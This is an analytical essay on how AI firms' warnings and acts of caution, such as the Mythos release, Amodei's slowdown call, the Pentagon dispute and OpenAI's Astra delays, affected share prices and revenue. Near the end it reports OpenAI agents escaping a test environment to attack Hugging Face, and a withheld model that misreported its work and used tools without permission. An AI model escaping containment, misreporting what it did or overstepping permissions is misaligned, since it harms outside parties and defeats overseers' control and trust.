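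In late March, Fortune (2026) reported on a draft blog post about the model that Anthropic had made public by mistake. In the draft, Anthropic described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned of a coming wave of models that would outpace defenders. On 7 April the company announced the model, limited access to about 40 organisations, and named CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among its partners.

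| Date in 2026 | News | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Reaction to the leak | −7% | −6% |
| 7 April | Official announcement, with both as partners | +6.2% | Nearly +5% |
| 9 April, morning | General fall in software shares | Between −4.7% and −7.7% | Down |
| 10 April, during the day | Further selling | About −7% | About −7% |

These price moves are not adjusted for moves in the wider market. The figures for the first two dates come from Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*, and the date of the first fall comes from PYMNTS's *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks*. The figures for 9 and 10 April come from Catenaa (2026) and the broker XTB (2026).

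The danger was the same on every date in the table, but the two companies' shares rose when investors learned that the companies would work with Anthropic and fell when investors worried that Anthropic would replace them. This pattern fits concern about competition much better than general fear of dangerous AI.

Catenaa's report links the fall on 9 April to Anthropic's decision to hold the model back. That may be partly right, since withholding a product can make claims about its power more believable. But Anthropic had announced the restriction two days earlier, when its partners' shares rose. There was optimism on 8 April about a ceasefire between the United States and Iran, but by the 9th the ceasefire looked fragile. *Software stocks selloff* (2026), an Investing.com report, also mentions a new model from Meta, new Anthropic tools for building agents, and comments by the investor Michael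 Burry about competitive threats. We can't tell how much each of these contributed from one morning's prices.

CrowdStrike's shares fell by nearly 17 per cent over four days after Anthropic announced an ordinary security tool in February, and by 7 per cent on the day after the leak about a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely. The periods differ in length, and investors may have absorbed some of the bad news in February. Still, the warning did not obviously make the reaction larger.

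Investors later changed their minds about what Mythos meant for security companies. *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* (Privette, 2026) tracked the shares of 13 of them from 2 January. The shares were already down 19.8 per cent by the end of March, and fell only about 7 per cent from there to their low point in April, when they were down 25.6 per cent. By 2 November they were up 64.4 per cent for the year, while the S&P 500 was up 10 per cent.

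Privette thinks investors had misread the situation, because companies still need help to repair a weakness across thousands of machines after AI finds it. AI also increases demand for security by producing more software to protect and finding more weaknesses in it. Reuters' *CrowdStrike shares fall as 'Mythos moment' fails to cheer investors* (2026) reported in June that Mythos had lifted demand for security software, although CrowdStrike's shares fell 7 per cent that day because its forecasts disappointed investors.

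The size of the rebound partly reflects how Privette built his index. It holds the same number of shares in each company, so companies with higher share prices count for more, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks contributed 47.4 percentage points of the gain. Privette cautions that his charts show the timing of events and do not prove what caused the price moves.

If Mythos did cause part of the rebound, then a warning raised the value of companies by making customers buy defences. But the gains in these figures went to shareholders in the security companies. Anthropic was still private, so the sell-off and recovery don't directly show whether the warning raised its own valuation.

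### AGI claims without a product

In each of these cases, investors could assess a model or tool, or at least a detailed description of one. A chief executive who only says that AGI is near gives them much less information. None of the three studies tests whether such statements move prices.

The effect of AGI claims on share prices would be hard to test. Executives repeat their forecasts so often that investors rarely learn anything new from them, and an important statement may coincide with other news. On Sunday 5 January 2025, Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Nvidia's shares rose by about 3.4 per cent on the Monday and fell by about 6.2 per cent on the Tuesday, so a study would find a gain if it measured one day and a loss of about 3 per cent if it measured two. Nvidia's chief executive was also due to give a major speech at a technology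 fair on the Monday evening. Investors bought before the speech and sold after it, and they may have paid no attention to Altman.

A better test would use many such statements, but only those in which the speaker gave an earlier date for AGI than before. It would exclude any made close to a model release or a company's results, and compare the abnormal returns that followed the rest with those on placebo dates. Few statements would remain. Andrews and Farboodi counted 16 release dates in 2025 alone, so excluding two weeks on either side of each would leave very little of the year.

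## How share prices responded to warnings and calls to slow down

### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Nvidia's shares rose 3 per cent that day, and for a few hours the company was worth more than $1 trillion for the first time.

This coincidence is weak evidence that fear sells AI shares, because investors had better reasons to buy. On 24 May, Nvidia had forecast revenue of about $11 billion for the coming quarter, roughly 50 per cent more than analysts expected, and its shares had jumped 24 per cent the next day. Its chief executive had also announced new products in Taiwan on 29 May, when US markets were closed for a holiday, so 30 May was the first day American investors could react to them.

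The gain didn't last either. Nvidia's shares fell by almost 6 per cent on 31 May, leaving a loss over the two days. The episode shows only that a very public warning, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, didn't end a boom in chip shares. The statement also didn't call for companies to build less, so it gave no reason to expect lower chip sales.

### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research, a small firm that sells investment research, published a warning about AI on Sunday 22 February 2026. It is written as a memo from June 2028, after AI agents have taken over much office work. In this scenario, workers who lose their jobs spend less, and companies that lose sales cut costs by buying more AI. Unemployment passes 10 per cent and the S&P 500 falls 38 per cent from its peak. The scenario includes no deaths, so the memo is an economic warning rather than a catastrophe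 warning.

On the Monday, the S&P 500 fell by about 1 per cent. Shares in American Express and DoorDash, which the memo presents as victims of AI, fell by around 7 per cent.

Citrini had offered no new data and called the memo a scenario, not a prediction. If it caused those falls, then a story alone, without a product, can change what investors do, which is the second premise of the critics' argument. But other news may also have contributed. President Trump had announced higher tariffs over the weekend, and cybersecurity shares were still falling after the launch of Claude Code Security. IBM lost 13 per cent after Anthropic described how Claude could modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that many IBM customers still use.

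Investors sold shares in companies that AI was expected to hurt, such as DoorDash, and a fall in DoorDash's share price does not raise money for OpenAI.

### A week of extinction warnings

In the week of 7 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger then backed him in a post, putting the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and adding that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" before Anthropic's IPO.

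Share prices fell that week, but the pattern does not suggest fear of AI. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 9/11/2026* (2026) gives weekly losses of 0.7 per cent for the Nasdaq Composite, 0.8 per cent for the S&P 500, 1.6 per cent for the Dow Jones and 2.4 per cent for the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies. The Nasdaq fell least, although it is full of technology companies and should have fallen most if investors were selling because of AI. The S&P 500's run of four daily losses had also begun the previous Friday, and ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 9/10/2026* (2026) attributes the last of them to oil prices.

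By Friday 11 September, investors were buying technology shares again. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, rose 1.81 per cent, according to 서울신문's *미국 증시, 기술주 강세에 일제히 상승 마감…반도체지수 1%대 상승* (2026). dpa-AFX's *Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) reported that nearly all of the "Magnificent 7", a group of very large American technology companies, also closed higher.

### What investors told Axios

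Axios asked people in finance that week whether the warnings bothered them. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said "No", and that whether a company might end civilisation didn't generally come up in his meetings. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was "far less worried" about the end of humanity than about AI causing a costly operational or security failure, similar to the faulty software update that wiped out a good part of CrowdStrike's market value a few years ago.

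Mandeep Singh, head of technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, came closest to agreeing with the critics. Some investors welcomed the attention the warnings were getting, and Singh told Axios, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow." The same article includes the argument, discussed earlier, that danger makes customers buy defences.

These remarks give the critics some support, because they show that people who follow the industry professionally could see the danger as good for business. But nobody in the article says that he paid more for a share because of it, or knows anyone who did. Singh said that the focus was on the revenue these companies could earn. Sarma suggests that most investors dismiss the risk of extinction altogether. Investors who do so aren't inferring from the danger that the technology must be valuable, so the warnings don't change what they would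 pay for shares, which roughly matches the week's share prices.

### The call to slow down

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a deliberate, worldwide slowdown in AI development. One danger he mentioned was that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the whole internet (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*). Altman and Musk said they agreed.

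This was both a catastrophe warning and a call for restraint. Investors had known for years that Amodei thought AI might go catastrophically wrong, but they had not seen the heads of three frontier companies agree, in one weekend, that the industry should slow down. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026), published the next day before markets opened, predicted much of what followed in its headline.

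On Monday, shares in companies that supply AI data centres fell around the world.

| Company | Business | Move on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| Marvell | Data centre chips | −7.3% |
| SK Hynix | Memory chips | More than −6% |
| ASML | Machines for making chips | −6% |
| Intel | Chips | −5.6% |
| Broadcom | Chips and networking | −4.8% |
| AMD | Chips | −4.4% |
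| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.4% |
| SpaceX | Rockets, satellites and xAI | −2% |
| Amazon | Hyperscaler | About −1.6%, morning |
| Meta | Advertising and AI models | About +1.4%, morning |
| Microsoft | Hyperscaler | +1.6%, morning |
| Alphabet | Hyperscaler, owner of Google | Almost +2%, morning |

The closing figures for American chip companies come from *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (정, 2026), and those for SoftBank and SpaceX from Choe. The figure for SK Hynix's fall comes from 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, and the figure for ASML's from The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Roytburg reported the morning prices.

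The S&P 500's communication services sector closed 2.79 per cent higher, while its technology sector lost 1.67 per cent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Alphabet and Meta are the largest companies in the communication services sector, so they probably kept their gains.

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell 5.86 per cent, while the S&P 500 fell only 0.48 per cent. Even if chip shares usually move twice as much as the market, the market's fall accounts for about one percentage point of the chip index's fall, leaving an abnormal return of nearly −5 per cent.

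### Spending or extinction

The simplest explanation for that Monday's share price moves is that investors were worried about chip orders. If AI companies train new models more slowly, they need fewer data centres, so Nvidia and its suppliers lose sales while the companies that have been paying for the data centres save money.

Analysts said much the same at the time. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson expected the hyperscalers to rely on the data centres they already had. He compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic. Amazon kept using the ones it had, and its cash flow surged. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, thought slower growth in AI spending might hurt companies' profits but should leave them with more cash, which would give share prices some support (刘, 2026, *综述丨人工智能股大跌拖累美国股指走低*).

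The timing fits this reading. Technology shares held up better than the rest of the market in the week Hubinger gave his odds of extinction, while chip shares fell sharply on Monday, the first session after Amodei asked for a slowdown. One could object that investors ignored two researchers but believed a chief executive, and that Monday's fall was a delayed reaction to the danger.

But fear of extinction doesn't explain which shares fell. Andrews and Farboodi's formula implies that shares in Alphabet and Nvidia would be worth the same if AI killed everyone. An investor who had become more afraid of dying might sell both, but would have little reason to sell Nvidia and buy Alphabet, which trains frontier models itself. In Europe, the shares that fell included those of Siemens Energy and Schneider Electric, which make electrical equipment. Investors would have good reason to single these companies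 out if they expected fewer data centres to need power, but not if they feared a threat to humanity.

The pattern has exceptions. Amazon spends as heavily on data centres as anyone, yet its shares fell. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes Nvidia's chips, lost only 1.2 per cent. Meta's shares may also have risen for a different reason. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up. That would benefit Meta's shareholders even if the company cancelled no data centres.

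The danger may have helped cybersecurity companies. Their US shares rose in early trading that morning while the market fell, according to a headline on the page of 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数跌6%，报11114.65点* (2026). Amodei's warning about agents taking over the internet was partly about hacking, so a rise would be expected if fear makes customers buy defences. As when security shares recovered after Mythos, the money went to companies that sell protection rather than to the one that gave the warning.

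### SoftBank and SpaceX

Nvidia's share price is largely irrelevant to whether such talk raises money for AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI were both private in September, so they had no public share price to show how investors revalued them on the Monday morning. Shares in SoftBank and SpaceX, the closest substitutes, both fell.

SoftBank's share price fell 10.7 per cent, the largest fall in the table. But that same weekend, Altman had also told Fortune that OpenAI would probably put off its IPO until 2027, which would make SoftBank wait longer for its money. That news alone could have lowered the share price, and one day's price change isn't enough to separate its effect from that of the safety announcement.

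SpaceX's shares fell 2 per cent just after its chief executive endorsed a slowdown in AI development, about 1.5 percentage points more than the S&P 500 fell. That is a small difference for one company on one day, and most of SpaceX's business is rockets and satellites. Still, neither company's share price suggests that a call for restraint makes investors want AI shares more.

The effect of a real slowdown on Anthropic is less obvious. Anthropic buys computing and doesn't sell chips, so like Alphabet it could keep selling its current models while spending less on the next ones. But it is worse off than Alphabet in that it has no advertising business and its valuation depends on very fast growth. If Ives is right, a slowdown would also give Anthropic's competitors time to catch up.

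### Oil, interest rates and doubt

Investors had other worries that Monday. Saudi Arabia had shut an important pipeline, and Brent crude closed at $105.68 a barrel. The yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5 per cent during the day for the first time since October 2023. Traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that Wednesday at about 90 per cent, and higher rates tend to hurt the shares of fast-growing companies most.

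Expensive oil and higher interest rates may well explain the half-point fall in the S&P 500, but only a little of the fall in chip shares. Both are bad for most companies, yet more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day. Higher rates also can't easily explain why investors sold Nvidia and bought Microsoft, because both companies depend heavily on future growth.

The rise in yields is very weak support for the view of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish that fear of extinction should push interest rates up. Oil prices, inflation and the Federal Reserve were all pushing yields up at the time, and the ten-year yield kept rising for the rest of the month, reaching 5.29 per cent on 30 September, long after the shock of Hubinger's post.

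A better reason for caution is that chip shares had been swinging sharply all summer. *Semiconductor stocks just had their worst week since 2020* (Amir, 2026) describes one slump in June. In early July, the same Philadelphia index lost 12 per cent in two days, which *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026) attributes to investors moving their money into software. Later that month, *U.S. chip stocks hit rocky patch. What's next?* (Reuters, 2026) reported that investors were already asking how long the spending boom could last. A fall of almost 6 per cent was large, but a proper event study would find other days in 2026 with falls as bad and no call for a slowdown. The case for blaming Amodei rests more on which companies fell and when than on the size of the fall.

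Many people also doubted that anyone would slow down. Luria pointed out that no laboratory had announced a halt to training, and said that until they did, "they're not actually slowing down". Amodei acknowledged in a CBS interview on the Sunday that China might not join in. President Trump played down the need for his government to hold AI back and called the fear of robots taking over "a hoax".

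This doubt makes the fall harder to interpret, because investors were pricing in only a chance of a slowdown. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a slowdown would halve the value of chip companies. A fall of 5 per cent would then mean that investors thought a slowdown about 10 percentage points more likely than they had on Friday. If so, they took the call for restraint fairly seriously as a threat to profits but still expected it to fail.

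### How long the falls lasted

Chip shares began to recover the next day. AMD was up 3.48 per cent early on Tuesday, according to *AMD Shares Rebound 3.48% as Chip Stocks Recover* (International Business Times, 2026).

| Index | Fri 11 Sept | Mon 14 Sept | Tue 15 Sept | Thu 17 Sept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor | +1.81% | −5.86% | About +0.5% | +3.14% |
| Nasdaq Composite | +0.96% | −0.56% | −0.78% | +1.69% |
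| S&P 500 | +0.86% | −0.48% | −0.45% | +1.14% |

Tuesday's figures for the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Fed begins policy meeting* (2026), and Thursday's figures from 서울신문's *미국 증시, 기술주 강세에 일제히 상승 마감…나스닥 1.69%↑* (2026). Tuesday's figure for chip shares is an estimate from index levels published during trading on Monday and Wednesday.

On Wednesday morning the chip index stood at 11,409.91 (每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数涨2%，英伟达股价上涨2.11%*, 2026), having recovered roughly 40 per cent of Monday's loss. Shares and bonds fell later that day, after the Federal Reserve took a tougher line on inflation than investors had hoped. Both rallied on Thursday, helped by cheaper oil, and the S&P 500 had its best day since early August (TheStreet Pro's *Tech-Led Rally Lifts S&P 500 To Best Day Since Early August*).

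By the end of the month, the technology-heavy Nasdaq had more than recovered. It closed at 26,861 on 30 September, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed despite cooler inflation report* (2026). That was 2 per cent above its level on the Friday before Amodei's essay, while the S&P 500 was almost exactly where it had been that Friday. Technology shares in general were therefore ahead of the market again within three weeks, whatever effect the call for a slowdown had on them.

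On Tuesday, Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, wrote that he saw "no signs of slowing" in customers' orders, and raised his estimate of the chip market in 2030 from $2.7 trillion to $3.2 trillion. Sources in the chip industry told the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES that demand would probably keep rising whatever Amodei said (Liu, 2026, *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand*). This is further evidence that investors had been worried about spending, because between Monday and Thursday they got reasons to think that companies would keep buying chips, but no reason to think that an AI catastrophe had become less likely.

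Later price moves are weak evidence of the call's effect. Chip shares fell again in mid-October because investors doubted that the AI boom could last, then recovered the following Monday, according to *AI stocks rally ahead of Meta earnings* (Ruberry, 2026). The fall came a month after Amodei's essay, and it is impossible to tell how much of that doubt, if any, came from the essay.

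## What warnings and caution have cost companies

Chip shares fell after Amodei's call for a slowdown, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a public share price at the time. Lawsuits, lost contracts and delayed products show more directly what such talk costs these companies. Those costs matter to the critics' third premise, because a company profits from its warnings only if they bring in more money than they lose. They also matter to the argument about costly signals, since investors have more reason to believe a warning that hurts the company giving it.

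People often mix up three kinds of cost. A company can lose money because somebody uses its warnings against it, because caution leads it to turn down a contract or hold back a model it could have sold, or because its AI does damage. Only the first two bear on whether the warnings are profitable, since damage done by AI is expensive whatever the chief executive has said about extinction.

### Executives' words in court

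On 12 November 2026, four non-profits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the complaint cites cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems, along with the companies' own acknowledgements that their technology might one day destroy humanity. The non-profits object that no other industry is allowed to treat unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all".

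American courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements as evidence against it. A warning in an S-1 protects a company from shareholders who say it hid the danger, but it can also help other plaintiffs show that the company knew of the danger and carried on.

An order to stop developing AI could cause Anthropic and OpenAI enormous losses, because they would be selling ageing models while their Chinese competitors kept improving. The expected loss is much smaller, because the plaintiffs' case is hard to win. They rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets private plaintiffs seek a court order or the return of money, but not damages. They must also have lost money or property themselves, which is presumably why they say the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from other work. Even if a judge accepts that, it would be extraordinary for a state court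 to halt the development of a whole technology.

It is also unclear how much the warnings contributed to the lawsuit. Zuckerberg has been much milder about the danger than Amodei or Musk, and the plaintiffs sued Meta anyway. Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, put bioweapons and cyberattacks first in the title of its announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). The non-profits could probably have sued over those dangers without quoting anyone on extinction, though their complaint would have been weaker.

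The cost of the warnings therefore depends on how much they raise the odds of an order. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an order would halve Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, and that its executives' statements make such an order more likely by one chance in a thousand. The expected cost of the statements to shareholders would then be $750 million. Investors don't seem to have worried much about this risk, since Anthropic priced its shares above the expected range six days after the plaintiffs filed the suit.

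### Hostile officials, a lost investor and a worried public

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of the AI he was helping to build. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups.

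Speaking out plainly hurt Anthropic by making it an enemy in the White House, but the financial effect is hard to estimate. Amodei took the conflict seriously enough to publish a long statement about how much Anthropic and the administration agreed on. He also wrote there that the company's revenue run rate had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, so customers hadn't been put off.

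In early 2026, according to press reports, the venture firm 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, decided against investing a nine-figure sum in Anthropic. The reports gave several political reasons, including the company's support for regulating AI. Anthropic hardly needed the money. It raised $30 billion that February, about three times what it had first sought, and even $1 billion from 1789 would have been only a thirtieth of that. Still, the case shows that talk of danger can drive away an investor, which critics who say such talk attracts money tend to leave out.

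Public fear might cost the companies more in the long run by leading to stricter laws and local opposition to data centres. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from about 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023.

The companies' warnings may have caused some of that rise, because the extinction statement came out in between. But during the same months, many people first used ChatGPT or first read that it might take their jobs. The figure stayed at about half in 2024 and 2025, while executives kept issuing warnings. If those warnings were the main cause of public concern, the figure should probably have kept rising.

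### OpenAI's board and the $86 billion share sale

People often cite the firing of Sam Altman as the time caution nearly destroyed an AI company. OpenAI's board removed him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". OpenAI was then arranging for employees to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture firm, at a valuation of $86 billion.

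Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. If they had left, OpenAI's shares might have been worth very little, so the share sale was in doubt. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

Altman returned within five days, and the share sale went ahead early in 2024 at a valuation of at least $80 billion, so employees who wanted to sell mainly faced a delay of a few weeks. Three of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman lost their seats. OpenAI's competitors gained a little. The Information reported that more than 100 OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic the weekend after he was fired.

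It is doubtful that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman out of caution about AI. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the firing for OpenAI, concluded that it followed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI published only a summary of that review. Sutskever later testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had written the other directors a 52-page memo, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

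Safety played a part in the OpenAI board's decision to fire Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors, has said that he several times gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. But her complaint is mainly that the directors couldn't rely on what he told them, and a board in any industry could fire a chief executive for that.

The investors' behaviour is more informative. Thrive, Khosla and Microsoft all wanted Altman back, and investors in OpenAI's October 2024 round got the right to reclaim their money if the company didn't restructure within two years. They may simply have disliked chaos, but a board willing to destroy the company for its mission evidently didn't make the shares worth more to them.

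### What Anthropic gave up before 2026

A month before the firing, Toner and two co-authors had published *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper on costly signals in AI. They gave Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot Claude as an example. Altman complained to Toner that the paper criticised OpenAI while praising its rival.

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it, partly to avoid speeding up a race between companies. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which soon became the best-known chatbot in the world. Nobody knows how much money this decision cost Anthropic's early investors, because the public might not have taken to Claude in the same way. By late 2026, though, those investors had done well, as Anthropic had listed at a higher valuation than OpenAI's latest private one.

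Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude did little to promote the company at the time, because few outsiders knew Claude existed until Anthropic wrote about it in March 2023. By then, investors had already seen from ChatGPT what such a product was worth.

Anthropic gave up revenue that is easier to measure in September 2025, when it stopped selling to companies under Chinese control. Amodei later put the loss at several hundred million dollars. Anthropic's run rate was a little over $5 billion at the time of the decision, so losing $300 million a year would have meant losing about 6 per cent of it. The company knew what these customers were paying, so it could predict this loss better than most. But it gave national security as the reason, and the decision gives investors no evidence about whether AI might kill everyone.

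### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

The largest loss on record began with a fairly small contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic signed the $200 million deal in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

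In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" if it didn't give way. Amodei refused, and Hegseth applied the label under two laws. Trump also ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products. On the night talks collapsed, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

The label did far more damage than losing the contract could have. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and many large American companies do some work for the military. In statements to the court that March, Anthropic's executives said that one partner's switch to a rival model had cost the company more than $100 million in expected revenue, and that talks worth about $180 million with financial companies had been disrupted.

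By September, Anthropic estimated the lost business at billions of dollars and said the label had damaged its reputation ahead of the IPO, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company had an interest in a large figure because it was trying to persuade judges that it had suffered serious harm.

If the loss was $3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue of $33.24 billion for that period would have been about 9 per cent higher without the dispute. At the IPO price of 22 times revenue, losing that much revenue every year might have reduced the company's valuation by $66 billion. The loss is hard to see in Anthropic's accounts because its revenue was growing so fast.

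In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the two designations against Anthropic. She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

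But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

The two courts disagree about why Anthropic lost business. Lin found that the government had punished the company for its views on AI safety, which would mean it lost the business because of what it said. The appeals court rejected that claim and thought the Pentagon had reasonable worries about the product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. On his view, Anthropic lost the business because of its caution, since the customer found the restrictions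 dangerous and bought elsewhere.

On either view, the dispute concerned weapons and surveillance, not extinction. Anthropic argued that AI is "not yet reliable enough" to use safely in autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' paraphrase. This argument is close to the opposite of hype, since a company trying to impress investors with its product's dangerous power would be unlikely to call it unreliable.

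Still, Anthropic became more popular with the public. Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store the weekend after the refusal, and some ChatGPT users said they were leaving over OpenAI's deal. Most of these people were paying nothing, and Anthropic would have needed more than four million new subscribers paying $20 a month for a year to make up $1 billion of lost business. It may have gained more from companies that liked that a supplier kept to its terms under pressure, but nobody has published a figure for that.

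### OpenAI slows Astra

OpenAI's losses in the summer of 2026 came from both caution and failure. In July, a group of its AI agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, and would slow development until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's published safety framework required the slowdown.

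Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the delay as possibly the first public example of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In this stage of training, a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, along with many smaller jobs that didn't meet the new security rules. The company wrote that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure.

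Monitoring may eventually cost more than the pause, because it doesn't end. OpenAI now runs automated checks on what its most capable models do in training, and estimates that these add roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the computing they monitor.

The delay to customers was short. OpenAI began rolling out Astra in early September, according to Fortune (2026), about four weeks after announcing the slowdown. Even a short delay can matter to a company growing as fast as OpenAI, whose revenue run rate rose 20 per cent between June and July. If the delay had set all of its growth back by a month, its revenue at that growth rate would have been about 17 per cent lower than without the delay until it caught up. The real loss was probably much smaller, because OpenAI could still sell its existing models.

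By 11 September, OpenAI had more demand than it could handle. It had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because Astra was using so much computing power, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. That same week, Altman was talking to staff about a voluntary slowdown coordinated with rivals. A company short of chips gives up less by slowing its training, since it can use some of those chips to serve paying customers. If its rivals slow down too, it doesn't lose customers to them.

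OpenAI would have had to secure its systems after the attack on Hugging Face even if it had never discussed catastrophe, so that work was a response to the failure rather than a cost of caution. The slowdown over Astra looks more like a choice to be cautious, because that model hadn't yet reached the public and OpenAI was acting on preliminary evidence. The company doesn't separate the two in its account. It also paused training in late September, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the controls the company now uses.

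### A model that OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also tended to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

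*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the company wanted its development to be safe whether a model was inside the company or in users' hands.

OpenAI lost a few weeks of sales and whatever it had spent on finishing the model. It released a better successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers didn't wait long.

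A company that cared only about money might have made the same decision. Businesses pay for agents that follow instructions and report honestly on their work, so an agent that lies is a bad product as well as a worrying one. The decision therefore isn't a clear example of giving up profit for safety, but it does count against the suspicion that OpenAI will release anything it can sell.

### The postponed listing

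Altman told Fortune on 11 September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because, "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He wanted to be able to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". He was happy to do the safety work as a private company (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

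If OpenAI delayed its IPO for safety reasons, the delay was the industry's most expensive act of caution yet, at least on paper. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the company filed for a possible IPO in June. By early November OpenAI had raised $11 billion privately, and later that month Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public.

But OpenAI hasn't lost the $70 billion between those sums, because it can still sell the shares it didn't issue, for more or for less. So far the wait doesn't seem to have hurt the valuation. According to Ma, the IPO that OpenAI put off could have valued it at $1 trillion, and November's private round valued it at $1.25 trillion. The delay does make employees and existing investors, such as SoftBank, wait longer before they can sell their shares on a stock exchange.

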